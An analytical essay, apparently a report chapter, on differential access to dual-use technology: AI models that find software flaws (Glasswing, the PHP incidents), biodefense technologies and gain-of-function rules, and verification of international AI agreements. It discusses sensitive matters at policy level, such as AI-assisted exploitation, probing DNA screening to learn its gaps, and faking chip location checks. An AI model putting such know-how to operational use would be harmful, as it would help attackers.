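The developer can still choose who uses the system first. Differential access means giving defenders a capability earlier, or in a stronger form, than others get it. An attacker can use a flaw only until the defender installs a patch, so a lead of a few months can help defenders even if everyone eventually gets the same tool.

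### Three levels of access

*Asymmetry by Design*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes three approaches, which become stricter as the AI becomes more capable.

| Approach | Who gets the capability | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Anyone, with extra help for important defenders | Open models can already do much the same | Criminals get it too, and nobody oversees its use |
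| Manage access | Vetted users, in tiers | Misuse would be serious but vetting can limit it | Vetting is slow and expensive, and small organizations may fail it |
| Deny by default | A few defenders, under close monitoring | It would give a small gang the abilities of a state | Everyone else is unprepared if an enemy builds or steals something similar |

Under managed access, a company that makes operating systems might get the model with almost no safeguards. An independent researcher might be able to use it to write a demonstration attack that proves a flaw is real, but not to plan a campaign against a named target. The public would get a version that refuses to do either.

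Even under the strictest approach, a developer can help people who never use the model by attacking their systems on request and reporting the flaws it finds. But a hospital, for example, would have to let the developer into its most sensitive systems, and it might not be able to afford the service.

The proposal uses a model's capability as a stand-in for its risk. It advises developers to rate a model by its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 on one kind of hacking and 5 on another counts as a 5. This is practical but crude, and *Asymmetry by Design* concedes that it's hard to justify any particular level of restriction without better studies of who would attack whom, and how.

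### Project Glasswing

The first large trial began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided against a general release. The company said that AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

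Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives two reasons for giving defenders the capability first. The partners' systems are a very large share of what attackers worldwide can target, so one partner's fix protects many people outside the program. Anthropic also expected other developers to reach similar abilities soon, perhaps including some who wouldn't be careful with them. One of the flaws the model found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

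By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic said progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations. A week later the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. In October Anthropic opened three tiers of access to qualifying security professionals and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

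Within six months, the company had gone from something close to "deny by default" to managed access. Whether the head start was long enough depends on how many flaws people repaired during it. If maintainers could repair 1,500 flaws a month (an invented figure), they would fix 4,500 of the ten thousand in three months. The other 5,500 would still be unrepaired when attackers caught up, and finding another ten thousand would not help.

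Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million directly to open-source security organizations. The credits can pay for writing and checking repairs as well as finding flaws, so the split is less uneven than it looks, but a funder who wants to add something should probably start with the people who patch the flaws.

### How much of a lead the model gave

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to break in. Anthropic had announced the two abilities together.

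Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, also reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

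The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

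This makes the restriction seem more justified and the program's headline number less impressive. Anthropic was mostly holding back the ability to exploit flaws, which attackers need more than defenders do. Defenders also benefit from that ability, since a working exploit shows that a flaw is real and how urgent it is. But they could already buy much of what they needed to find flaws, and a foundation could pay for more searching with public models without having to decide whom to trust.

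The seven months also give a rough idea of how long the lead could last. If other developers only kept up with the trend, one of them would match Mythos Preview around November 2026, or as early as July at the short end of the range. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most assessments expect China to have such models in slightly less than a year, if it doesn't have them already. A program that needs three years to protect hospitals can't rely on a lead this short.

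### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In 2024, after an outside audit, one of its developers noticed the first signs of a serious flaw. Nobody knew how to exploit it, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the security team needed consensus to act. Work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls this delay "a structural failure".

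On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began an AI-assisted audit of PHP as part of an OpenAI program. Twelve days later it reported an attack that let an outsider run code on a server (remote code execution, or RCE). OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day. Fixes for that flaw and a related one came out on October 21, 71 days after the report, even though people had worked through weekends on the repair.

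Two reports of the same flaw on the same day suggest that good tools tend to find the same flaws. That tendency helps defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but it also means a defender who waits can't count on being the only one who knows about a flaw. The coincidence is limited evidence, because Calif was working in OpenAI's program and the two searches may have had a lot in common.

The biggest web hosts received the fix before the public, under an agreement to keep it secret. On October 20 the flaws' identification numbers leaked, and the PHP project released the fix a day early. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to check that it had installed. Some European governments took servers offline, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP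 Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026).

Attackers had started before the leak. Amazon recorded an attempt on October 17, and mass activity followed soon after the release, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). But attempts are much more common than break-ins. About five days after the release, the security practitioner Sanabria had seen evidence of successful attacks only on decoy servers, and none of the publicly available attack code seemed to work. On October 28, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and entered a network connected to the US government.

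The mass hijacking of websites that many people feared had not happened by the end of October. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) gives much of the credit to the secrecy agreement, which largely held, and some to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Both explanations are plausible, and a single case can't show how much each contributed. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced an emergency or overreacted.

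### Why the deployment lag differs from server to server

Attackers could use the PHP flaws by October 17 at the latest. A host that had installed the repair by then had no deployment lag. An operator who installed it on the day of its release had a lag of at least four days, and one who still hadn't installed it on October 30 had been exposed for about two weeks. The verdict in the invented vaccine example depended on whether a single lag was longer than 14 months, but here the lag varied between servers, and an average would hide the ones that matter most.

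Take 1,000 servers, with invented figures. Six hundred have the repair before any attacker is ready, 300 get it ten days after, and 100 take 100 days. The exposure is

(300 × 10) + (100 × 100) = 13,000 server-days.

The slowest tenth of the servers, 100 in all, accounts for 77% of the exposure. If half of them switched to automatic updates and also got the repair in ten days, total exposure would fall by 4,500 server-days, or about a third. Telling the big hosts even earlier would not reduce exposure.

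Better tools for finding flaws can also make the lag longer. PHP's security team is a small group of volunteers and contractors. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that one of them reads each report and tries to reproduce it before giving a verdict. Between July 1 and the October release, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI is part of the reason there are so many reports, though it also helps the team sort them.

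A release doesn't always end the lag, either. In November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which was there because an October repair had been incomplete, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. Another flaw became public two days after the October release and still had no patch in mid-November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*), so for weeks attackers could read about a flaw that operators couldn't patch.

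### The December dispute over cryptography

A weakness in an encryption method is harder to repair than a flaw in one program, because thousands of products may use the method and replacing it everywhere can take years. Later updates also won't protect messages encrypted with that method that someone has already copied.

In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which are separate from the results on newer encryption methods that Anthropic published on November 30. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026)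 reported that the unpublished weaknesses concern cryptography now in use, and that US officials had urged a faster switch to replacements but saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

The two companies answered on December 5 with a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, but did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

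The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favors careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

Goldwasser and the companies agree on restricting the findings, which is easy to defend while people are still replacing the old methods. The case for a pause depends on how attackers would otherwise learn of the next weakness. If they would steal it from an American laboratory, or get it from a model the laboratory had released, a year's pause could delay them by a year. If they would find it themselves on the same date anyway, the pause would make defenders start replacing the method a year later and leave them exposed a year longer. The CSIS estimate of China's progress makes the second possibility hard to dismiss,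 although skill at hacking software doesn't guarantee skill at breaking codes.

### Who chooses the defenders

The National Security Agency is also an awkward example of a defender because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. *Asymmetry by Design* cites EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the agency used from at least 2012. Microsoft fixed the flaw it exploited only in 2017, about a month before outsiders published the tool. Anyone with early access to flaws can keep some of them secret. Developers can reduce this danger by requiring recipients to report the flaws they find to the software's maker within a fixed time, though this would be hard to enforce against an intelligence agency.

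When a company chooses who gets early access, it also decides which businesses and countries are protected first. JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's launch partners. Developments Today's *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven* notes, citing the news site Rest of World, that most governments and central banks had no access at first. They still benefit when Microsoft or Apple fixes its products, but those fixes don't protect software a central bank wrote for itself. *The dual use gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests asking who receives the defensive benefits of AI, since small organizations and local governments may lack the tools or staff to take advantage of them.

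OpenAI's program offers tiers of access to defenders who qualify, and it reaches more people than Glasswing did at first. But some of the researchers who coined "differential access" object in Lawfare that neither company has a concrete plan for turning access into protection at the organizations that need it most. Expert help with installing updates might do more for a rural hospital than access to a powerful model.

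Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that the US government should lead a larger program. That would make the choice of who gets access less commercial, but it might also exclude useful people, since many maintainers of the world's open-source software are not American. The R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new*, which opposes tiered access, describes a federal decision that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models and led the company to pause a rollout. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over this kind of work.

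Giving more defenders access protects more systems but makes leaks more likely. If each organization had a 1% chance of leaking an unpatched flaw (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% with 50 organizations and 87% with 200. A developer can limit this risk by showing each organization only the flaws in its own products. Stolen logins are less serious because the developer can cancel them, whereas nobody can take back a published flaw. A leaked biological design would be worse still, since there may be no patch for it.

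### What data would show that a head start worked

The number of flaws found is the easiest figure to publish, but it reveals little about safety. Someone deciding whether to fund or repeat a program like Glasswing should ask for these figures instead:

1. The date when a rival or open model could do the same work without restrictions. This shows how long the head start really lasted.
2. The share of the flaws that maintainers had repaired by that date, and the share of affected machines that had installed the repairs.
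3. The number of flaws from the program that attackers also found, and whether they did so before or after the repair. If attackers never find most of them, repairing them prevented few break-ins.
4. The number found by an older, public model with the same budget. The difference is what early access to the new model added.
5. Break-ins at organizations inside and outside the program, before and after it began.

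The last comparison needs care because attackers can change targets. Suppose break-ins through software in the program fall from 40 a year to 30, while those through other software rise from 40 to 60. The program may have prevented 30 break-ins a year, if both figures would otherwise have risen to 60. Or it may have pushed some attackers toward easier victims, and so caused part of the rise in break-ins through other software. An evaluator could check whether the same gangs had switched from software in the program to other software.

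The PHP case allows a smaller version of this test. Some hosts had the repair before October 21 and others didn't, so investigators could compare how often attackers broke into each group. The early hosts are large companies with generally better security, so the fairest comparison would be with similar hosts left off the list.

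## Applying the tests to biodefense

Biological technologies include some of the easiest to classify and some of the hardest. Some biological defenses are easy to classify because, unlike AI that finds software flaws, they give an attacker almost no help. Mistakes with the hardest technologies do more harm because nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading.

The table shows how four tests apply to biodefense: the level at which to judge a technology, its likely net effect, whether it still favors defenders when attackers have it too, and who should have access.

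| Technology | Judge it by | Likely net effect | What an attacker gains | Access | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air filters, germicidal light, masks | The product | Less harm from airborne disease | Very little | Everyone | Risk-reducing |
| Testing people for new infections | The product | Less harm, if health services act on the results | Very little | Everyone | Risk-reducing |
| Collecting unknown animal viruses | The knowledge it produces | Disputed | Data that could help in altering viruses | Vetted researchers | Unclear |
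| Screening orders for DNA | The seller's use of it | Fewer successful attacks | A way to learn what the screen misses | Sellers only | Risk-reducing if sellers guard it |
| mRNA vaccines | The product | Less harm | Little | Wide, with some checks | Risk-reducing |
| Vaccines carried by a modified virus | The methods each project develops | Depends on the methods | Sometimes a way to enhance a pathogen | Review of each project | Depends on the design |
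| Animal vaccines that spread by themselves | The methods each project develops | Depends on the methods | Possibly a way to make viruses spread better | Review of each project | Depends on the design |
| Making a pathogen more dangerous to study it | The capability | Uncertain, with a possible pandemic | The pathogen or the method | Few people or none | Risk-increasing unless its sponsors show otherwise |

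### Cleaner air and masks

Filters trap the particles that carry germs through the air, germicidal lamps disable germs with ultraviolet light, and masks stop people from breathing them in. None of these depends on knowing which germ is in the room, so a school can protect itself before anyone has identified a new virus. An attacker could use an air filter only to clean air.

In a well-mixed room, the amount of virus in the air is inversely proportional to how fast clean air replaces it. Suppose ventilation replaces the air twice an hour, and a filter does the work of four more replacements. Clean air now arrives three times as fast, so the virus falls to a third of its earlier level. Suppose also that each infected person infects 1.5 others, half of them in rooms like this (all these figures are invented). If filters cut the infections in those rooms to a third, each infected person infects

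0.75 + 0.75/3 = 1

other person, and the outbreak stops growing. With filters in only half of the rooms, the figure is 1.25, which is half the improvement. Partial coverage therefore helps in proportion, unlike half a border wall.

Some ultraviolet lamps can hurt people's eyes and skin. This is an ordinary product hazard that better lamps can reduce, and it is of no use to an attacker.

A more serious concern is that an army with enough good masks would have less to fear from its own biological weapons. The biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, notes that the United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might harm friendly troops. But masks sold cheaply to everyone would also protect the people an army might attack, so the danger comes from one side stockpiling masks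 in secret.

### Detecting pathogens and screening DNA orders

"Pathogen detection" covers projects that deserve different verdicts. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink et al., 2021) compares monitoring people for new infections with collecting viruses from wild animals. Some researchers have proposed gathering hundreds of thousands of animal samples to predict which viruses might jump to humans. Unlike testing people for new infections, this work could infect those who collect and handle the samples, and it would produce data linking viruses' genes to their effects, which could help someone engineer a worse virus.

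Musunuri and colleagues also cite doubts that broad surveys of animal viruses do much to prevent outbreaks. Researchers who expect better predictions will disagree, so the net effect of these surveys is unclear. But a funder needn't settle the dispute, because disease surveillance in people provides early warning without adding to the danger.

In DNA-synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check who the customer is and compare the order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms. The seller sees every order, so it can enforce the distinction between permitted and forbidden uses. However, a buyer refused by companies that screen carefully can try one that doesn't, so screening by most companies may protect much less than it seems to. Sandbrink argued in 2023 that governments should make a basic level of screening mandatory.

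AI can also weaken screening by designing a sequence that works like a dangerous one but doesn't resemble it. Sandbrink therefore wants screening software to predict what a sequence does. Sandberg adds that benchtop machines, which let laboratories make their own DNA, will require further innovation, since no outside seller sees the order.

The screening software needs protection. Someone who could test sequences on it without limit might learn what it misses, just as a gang could use an intrusion detector to improve its malware. Screening companies should share the software with one another and keep records of who uses it, but they shouldn't publish it.

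### Vaccine platforms

A vaccine platform is a method for making many vaccines by changing one component. An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells genetic instructions for making a piece of the pathogen, which the immune system learns to recognize. A viral-vector vaccine uses a modified virus to deliver such instructions.

Immunity to the carrier virus limits the use of viral vectors, because some people already have it and others develop it after one dose. Researchers have therefore engineered carriers that escape this immunity. Musunuri and colleagues warn that knowledge from this work could also help someone make a pathogen that escapes immunity. Safer solutions include using carrier viruses from animals, or giving the carrier a coating that its offspring don't inherit.

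Musunuri and colleagues prefer mRNA vaccines, which they consider fast to develop and low in dual-use risk. But *From Global Insights to Local Action* (2026) points out that their speed of design and manufacture also raises security concerns, and recommends oversight of genetic material from dangerous strains. The two positions are compatible because an mRNA project may need checks on its materials without requiring anyone to learn how to build a more dangerous virus.

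A funder also can't simply drop viral vectors. According to *Strategic and Technical Considerations in Manufacturing Viral Vector Vaccines* (2025), health services may need a vaccine that works quickly after a single dose once an outbreak has begun, and viral vectors can be useful for this. The funder can pay for manufacturing these vaccines while refusing to fund research on how to escape immunity. Nielsen's concern that a government might use a vaccine to support biological warfare applies to both platforms.

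Reviewers can easily miss the dangerous part of a vaccine project when the virus in it is harmless. *Insidious Insights* (Sandbrink, Alley et al., 2022) found that oversight rules generally didn't cover knowledge that researchers could transfer from one virus to another. Gene therapy has the same problem.

### How redesign can change the verdict on animal vaccines

Rats spread Lassa fever, which causes more than 300,000 infections a year in parts of West Africa, according to National Geographic's *The controversial quest to make a contagious vaccine*. Vaccinating the rats could prevent many of these infections, but it's impossible to catch and inject them all. Vaccines in bait have worked for some wild animals but are impractical for many others. Transmissible vaccines are appealing because a virus carries them from one animal to the next.

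Musunuri and colleagues object that this work would reward researchers for learning to make viruses spread better, stay genetically stable and escape immunity. The vaccine could also change after release. The live oral polio vaccine can spread from person to person, and during sustained spread it has regained the ability to cause polio.

Streicker, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Developing transmissible vaccines for animal infections*, tried to design out these dangers. The 23 authors included both supporters and critics of the idea. One of them, Kevin Esvelt, had also signed Sandbrink, Watson and colleagues' 2021 letter *Safety and security concerns regarding transmissible vaccines*. They proposed that developers should:

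- take a virus from the species they want to vaccinate, and return it only to that species;
- choose a virus that doesn't spread among other species;
- reject any virus they would first have to weaken, because it could evolve back;
- avoid any technique that could do harm if someone applied it to a human virus.

The last rule, which deals directly with dual use, forbids new ways of making a virus spread better, even if they would improve the vaccine. Streicker and colleagues suggest that developers who need to reach more animals could release more of the vaccine instead. They also want early versions to lose their added gene quickly, so that an escaped prototype wouldn't last long. As of 2024, they knew of no release of such a vaccine into a natural population.

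A transferable vaccine is a more radical redesign. Workers could put a paste on one animal's fur, for example, and others would swallow it while grooming that animal. The vaccine goes no further than those animals, so it doesn't require a virus that spreads. The Varsity's *Self disseminating vaccines might end next pandemic* (2022) reports that critics of transmissible vaccines consider this approach safer.

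The drawback is lower coverage. Let r be the average number of other animals to which each vaccinated animal passes the vaccine. One treated animal then leads to 1 + r vaccinated animals with a transferable vaccine. With a transmissible vaccine, the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r),

provided that r is below one and few animals receive the vaccine twice. If r is 0.8, the totals are 1.8 and 5. To reach 9,000 animals, workers would have to treat 5,000 with the transferable vaccine but only 1,800 with the transmissible one. If r is above one, the transmissible vaccine can keep spreading without further help, which makes it both more attractive and harder to stop.

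A funder can therefore ask what it would cost to treat the extra 3,200 animals. If that is affordable, the transferable vaccine provides the same protection without the research that worried Musunuri and colleagues. If workers can't reach enough animals, Streicker and colleagues' rules are a compromise, though another laboratory could adopt the idea without following them.

### Research that alters pathogens, and the American rules

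Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Researchers may make a virus spread more easily, for example, to learn which natural mutations health services should watch for. Such work can be useful, and knowledge of coronavirus mutations has helped manufacturers update vaccines. But a successful experiment creates the dangerous capability immediately, and a rule about permitted uses can't undo a virus's escape or a method's publication.

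Sometimes a safer experiment can answer the same question. Musunuri and colleagues describe a version of the covid-19 virus that can complete only one round of infection. It shares much of the real virus's behavior, and researchers can study it under less strict containment.

The United States Government (2026) adopted its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on July 20, 2026. Earlier rules had applied mainly to listed research, such as seven kinds of experiment on 15 biological agents. The new policy covers any biological agent and defines "dangerous gain-of-function research" in two parts.

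One part is a list of seven outcomes: making an agent more harmful, weakening immunity or vaccines against it, making it resist treatment or escape detection, helping it survive or spread, changing which hosts or tissues it infects, making hosts more vulnerable, and recreating an extinct or eradicated agent. The other part is that the research could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an epidemic that overwhelms hospitals. Information that helps other people do harm also counts, which may include some of the transferable knowledge that worried Sandbrink, Alley and colleagues.

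The government won't fund research that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, if it also meets the condition about consequences. If research only has the potential to do so, the government can fund it only after an independent body reviews it and is satisfied that it falls outside the prohibited category. "Potential" means that experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". The policy gives no number for "substantial risk" or "non-trivial likelihood", so reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether an experiment with a 5% chance of making a virus more transmissible needs a review or is forbidden.

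*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by the federal preparedness agency ASPR, calls the policy "a single, clear standard". Lipsitch, who has long supported stricter controls, disagrees. He says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that officials could implement the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Other experts told Infection Control Today (2026) that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

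Tuberculosis research shows the difficulty. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that about half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A study of how the bacterium resists drugs could easily involve an outcome on the list. Whether the study is "dangerous" would then depend on the vague condition about consequences. Suspended projects must wait until agencies issue guidance and set up the review.

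The policy also leaves gaps. It bars federal money, but stopping privately funded work would require a new law. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list of concerns. Scientists can therefore usually design a new biological agent on a computer without going through the policy's checks, but they need to go through them before using federal money to make one that might be dangerous. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor AI in biology without banning its use.

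### Language models and biological design tools

Sandbrink's 2023 paper divides the AI systems that might help an attacker into two classes. Language models such as GPT-4 learn mainly from text and can explain existing knowledge or guide someone through an experiment. Biological design tools learn from biological data and help scientists design new proteins or other biological agents.

In the earlier formula, A × S × H, language models mainly increase the number of attempts (A) and each attempt's chance of success (S). Sandbrink thinks they may encourage attempts just by making success look easier. Design tools mainly increase the harm from a success (H), because a skilled group might use them to make a pathogen worse than any in nature. If a language model doubled S and a design tool doubled H, expected harm would quadruple.

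Sandbrink recommended that developers keep powerful language models on their own servers, let outsiders test them for dangerous abilities before release, and withhold dangerous biological help from the general public. Scientists who need that help could get it by proving their identity and showing that their work had undergone a safety review. These controls are easier to apply when only a few companies can afford to build the best models, although Sandbrink noted that open models were often only months behind.

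Design tools are harder to restrict. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) estimated that RoseTTAFold, a tool for predicting protein structures, would cost about $10,000 to train, compared with a reported $63 million for GPT-4. It was trained with less than 1/250 of the computing power at which a 2023 order required developers of biological models to report to the US government. Universities publish many such tools for anyone to download, and the people best able to misuse them may have legitimate access anyway.

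For these reasons, Sandbrink relied more on law enforcement, intelligence and DNA screening, and proposed restricted access only for some design tools. Since many academic developers can't afford to run a secure service, he suggested a publicly maintained platform for vetted users. Moulange and colleagues listed 25 possible measures and favored seven, including restricted access, customer checks and tests for dangerous capabilities. They acknowledged that there was no agreement yet on which design tools were dangerous enough to regulate.

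A 2022 study by Urbina and colleagues had already shown that a drug-discovery model can be used to design toxic molecules. Together with software that predicts toxicity, the model generated known nerve agents and new compounds that the software rated equally toxic. Drug designers need to predict toxicity so they can avoid it, but the same predictions are useful to someone who wants to cause it. The study produced only designs, which someone would still have to turn into chemicals. Sandbrink also expects AI to increase the possible harm from chemical weapons less than that from biological weapons, because chemicals don't spread from person to person.

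### What the trial with 153 novices shows

Active Site's trial tested the claim that language models lower barriers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report randomly assigning 76 novices to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

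The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. They worked with a harmless virus, received objectives but no instructions, and couldn't ask other people for help. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Although AI didn't raise the share of people who completed the three core tasks, it seemed to help with particular steps. In growing cells, for example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished about six days sooner on average. A later analysis that combined all five tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

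The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't quickly turn most novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't show that AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With only nine successes in total, the results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

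The trial was easier in some ways than a real attempt to build a virus, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. But they had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker might take years or already have training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

A newer model could make fewer of the errors in DNA sequences and materials that held participants back, or it could control laboratory equipment so that the user needs less skill. An AI developer deciding whether to release a model in late 2026 could reuse the trial's design but would need new results.

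### Whether biology favors attack

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, claims in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that attackers have an advantage over defenders in biology. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes the same claim.

OpenAI is trying to help defenders move faster. On May 29, 2026, it announced a program that gives vetted developers free use of GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes the first partners. Fourth Eon Biosecurity is testing the model in software that screens DNA orders by what the sequences do. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to build it into a system for engineering proteins, so Sandbrink's distinction between language models and design tools is already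 becoming less clear.

Amodei's claim is consistent with the case for OpenAI's program, because defenders need a head start more if attackers have the advantage. But the program can reduce harm only if better analysis leads to faster protection, and OpenAI's announcement mostly describes what its partners hope to do.

One partner, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, aims to develop vaccines within 100 days. Suppose an outbreak begins with ten cases and doubles every week. By day 100, there would be

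10 × 2^(100/7) ≈ 200,000 cases.

If AI cut the wait to 80 days, there would be about 28,000 cases when the vaccine was ready. If the wait stayed at 100 days but filters and masks slowed the doubling time to two weeks, there would be only about 1,400. These figures are invented, and they leave out the time it takes to manufacture the vaccine and give it to people. With a longer wait, slowing the spread would matter even more. The program also supports work on early detection and ways to slow disease without drugs, which in this example would reduce the attacker's advantage more than a faster vaccine would.

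## Applying the tests to verification and monitoring

A company that makes DNA to order can enforce rules about dangerous sequences because it sees every order it receives, but nobody sees all the AI training in the world. If the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size, each would suspect the other of training them secretly, and whichever kept its word might fall behind. Verification technology lets each party to an agreement check that the others are complying, so it can allow agreements that no government would otherwise sign. But it can also give a government a detailed view of a rival's computers, which would help its intelligence agencies and military.

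### How one government could check another's AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that a country has described its use of AI chips accurately, that this use follows the rules, that known data centers aren't doing anything else, and that the country has no hidden data centers. A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so doing three of them well does little to help if the fourth is poor.

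The simplest way to locate chips is to register them as they leave the factory, then send inspectors to count them and install cameras that would show anyone removing them. A server can also check a chip's location remotely, by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip is at most 1,000 km away and can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

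Inspectors also need to know what the chips were used for. In "compute accounting", a data center keeps a record of its jobs, and inspectors check the record by rerunning parts of some jobs or measuring the chips' power use. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors can confirm 6.9 million of them. A forbidden training run that needs five million chip-hours could not have fit in the unconfirmed 300,000. But 20 such data centers would together have six million unconfirmed chip-hours, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

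Inspectors can interview staff and encourage them to report violations. AI could help by searching satellite images for hidden data centers, comparing logs with power readings, or examining a developer's code. Some proposals go beyond checking and include a lock built into the chips or servers to block forbidden work.

### The second use of each method

| Method | What it is for | Second use | A way to limit the second use |
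|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and location checks | Finding smuggled or hidden chips | Choosing targets for missiles or sabotage | Reveal only the country |
| Records of computing use | Finding forbidden training | Stealing models, data and methods | Check the records on a secure computer that reports only the result |
| Inspectors and sensors | Confirming what a data center reports | Spying on the site or damaging it | Escort the inspectors and agree on the sensors' design |
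| AI that analyzes images, logs and code | Finding violations in large amounts of data | Tracking citizens | Restrict what the AI receives, and erase its memory afterward |
| Locks on chips or servers | Preventing violations | Disabling another country's machines | Require several parties to approve a shutdown |

Governments have accepted some of these dangers before. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, although either could have used the information to choose targets. Stolen secrets may be a bigger obstacle, because a rival that copies a model can use it at once and the country it was stolen from can't take it back.

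### Surveillance as a disputed case

Bostrom recommended surveillance in 2002 partly because it makes necessary regulation easier to enforce, and he saw a strong initial case for pursuing it "as vigorously as possible". Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default and notes that many people see it as a tool of tyranny.

How intrusive the surveillance is matters a great deal. In 2019 Bostrom described an extreme system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. He meant it for a world where a new technology had made it easy for small groups to cause mass destruction. In *d/acc*, Buterin objects to such systems on the grounds that the central authority is often the source of the danger.

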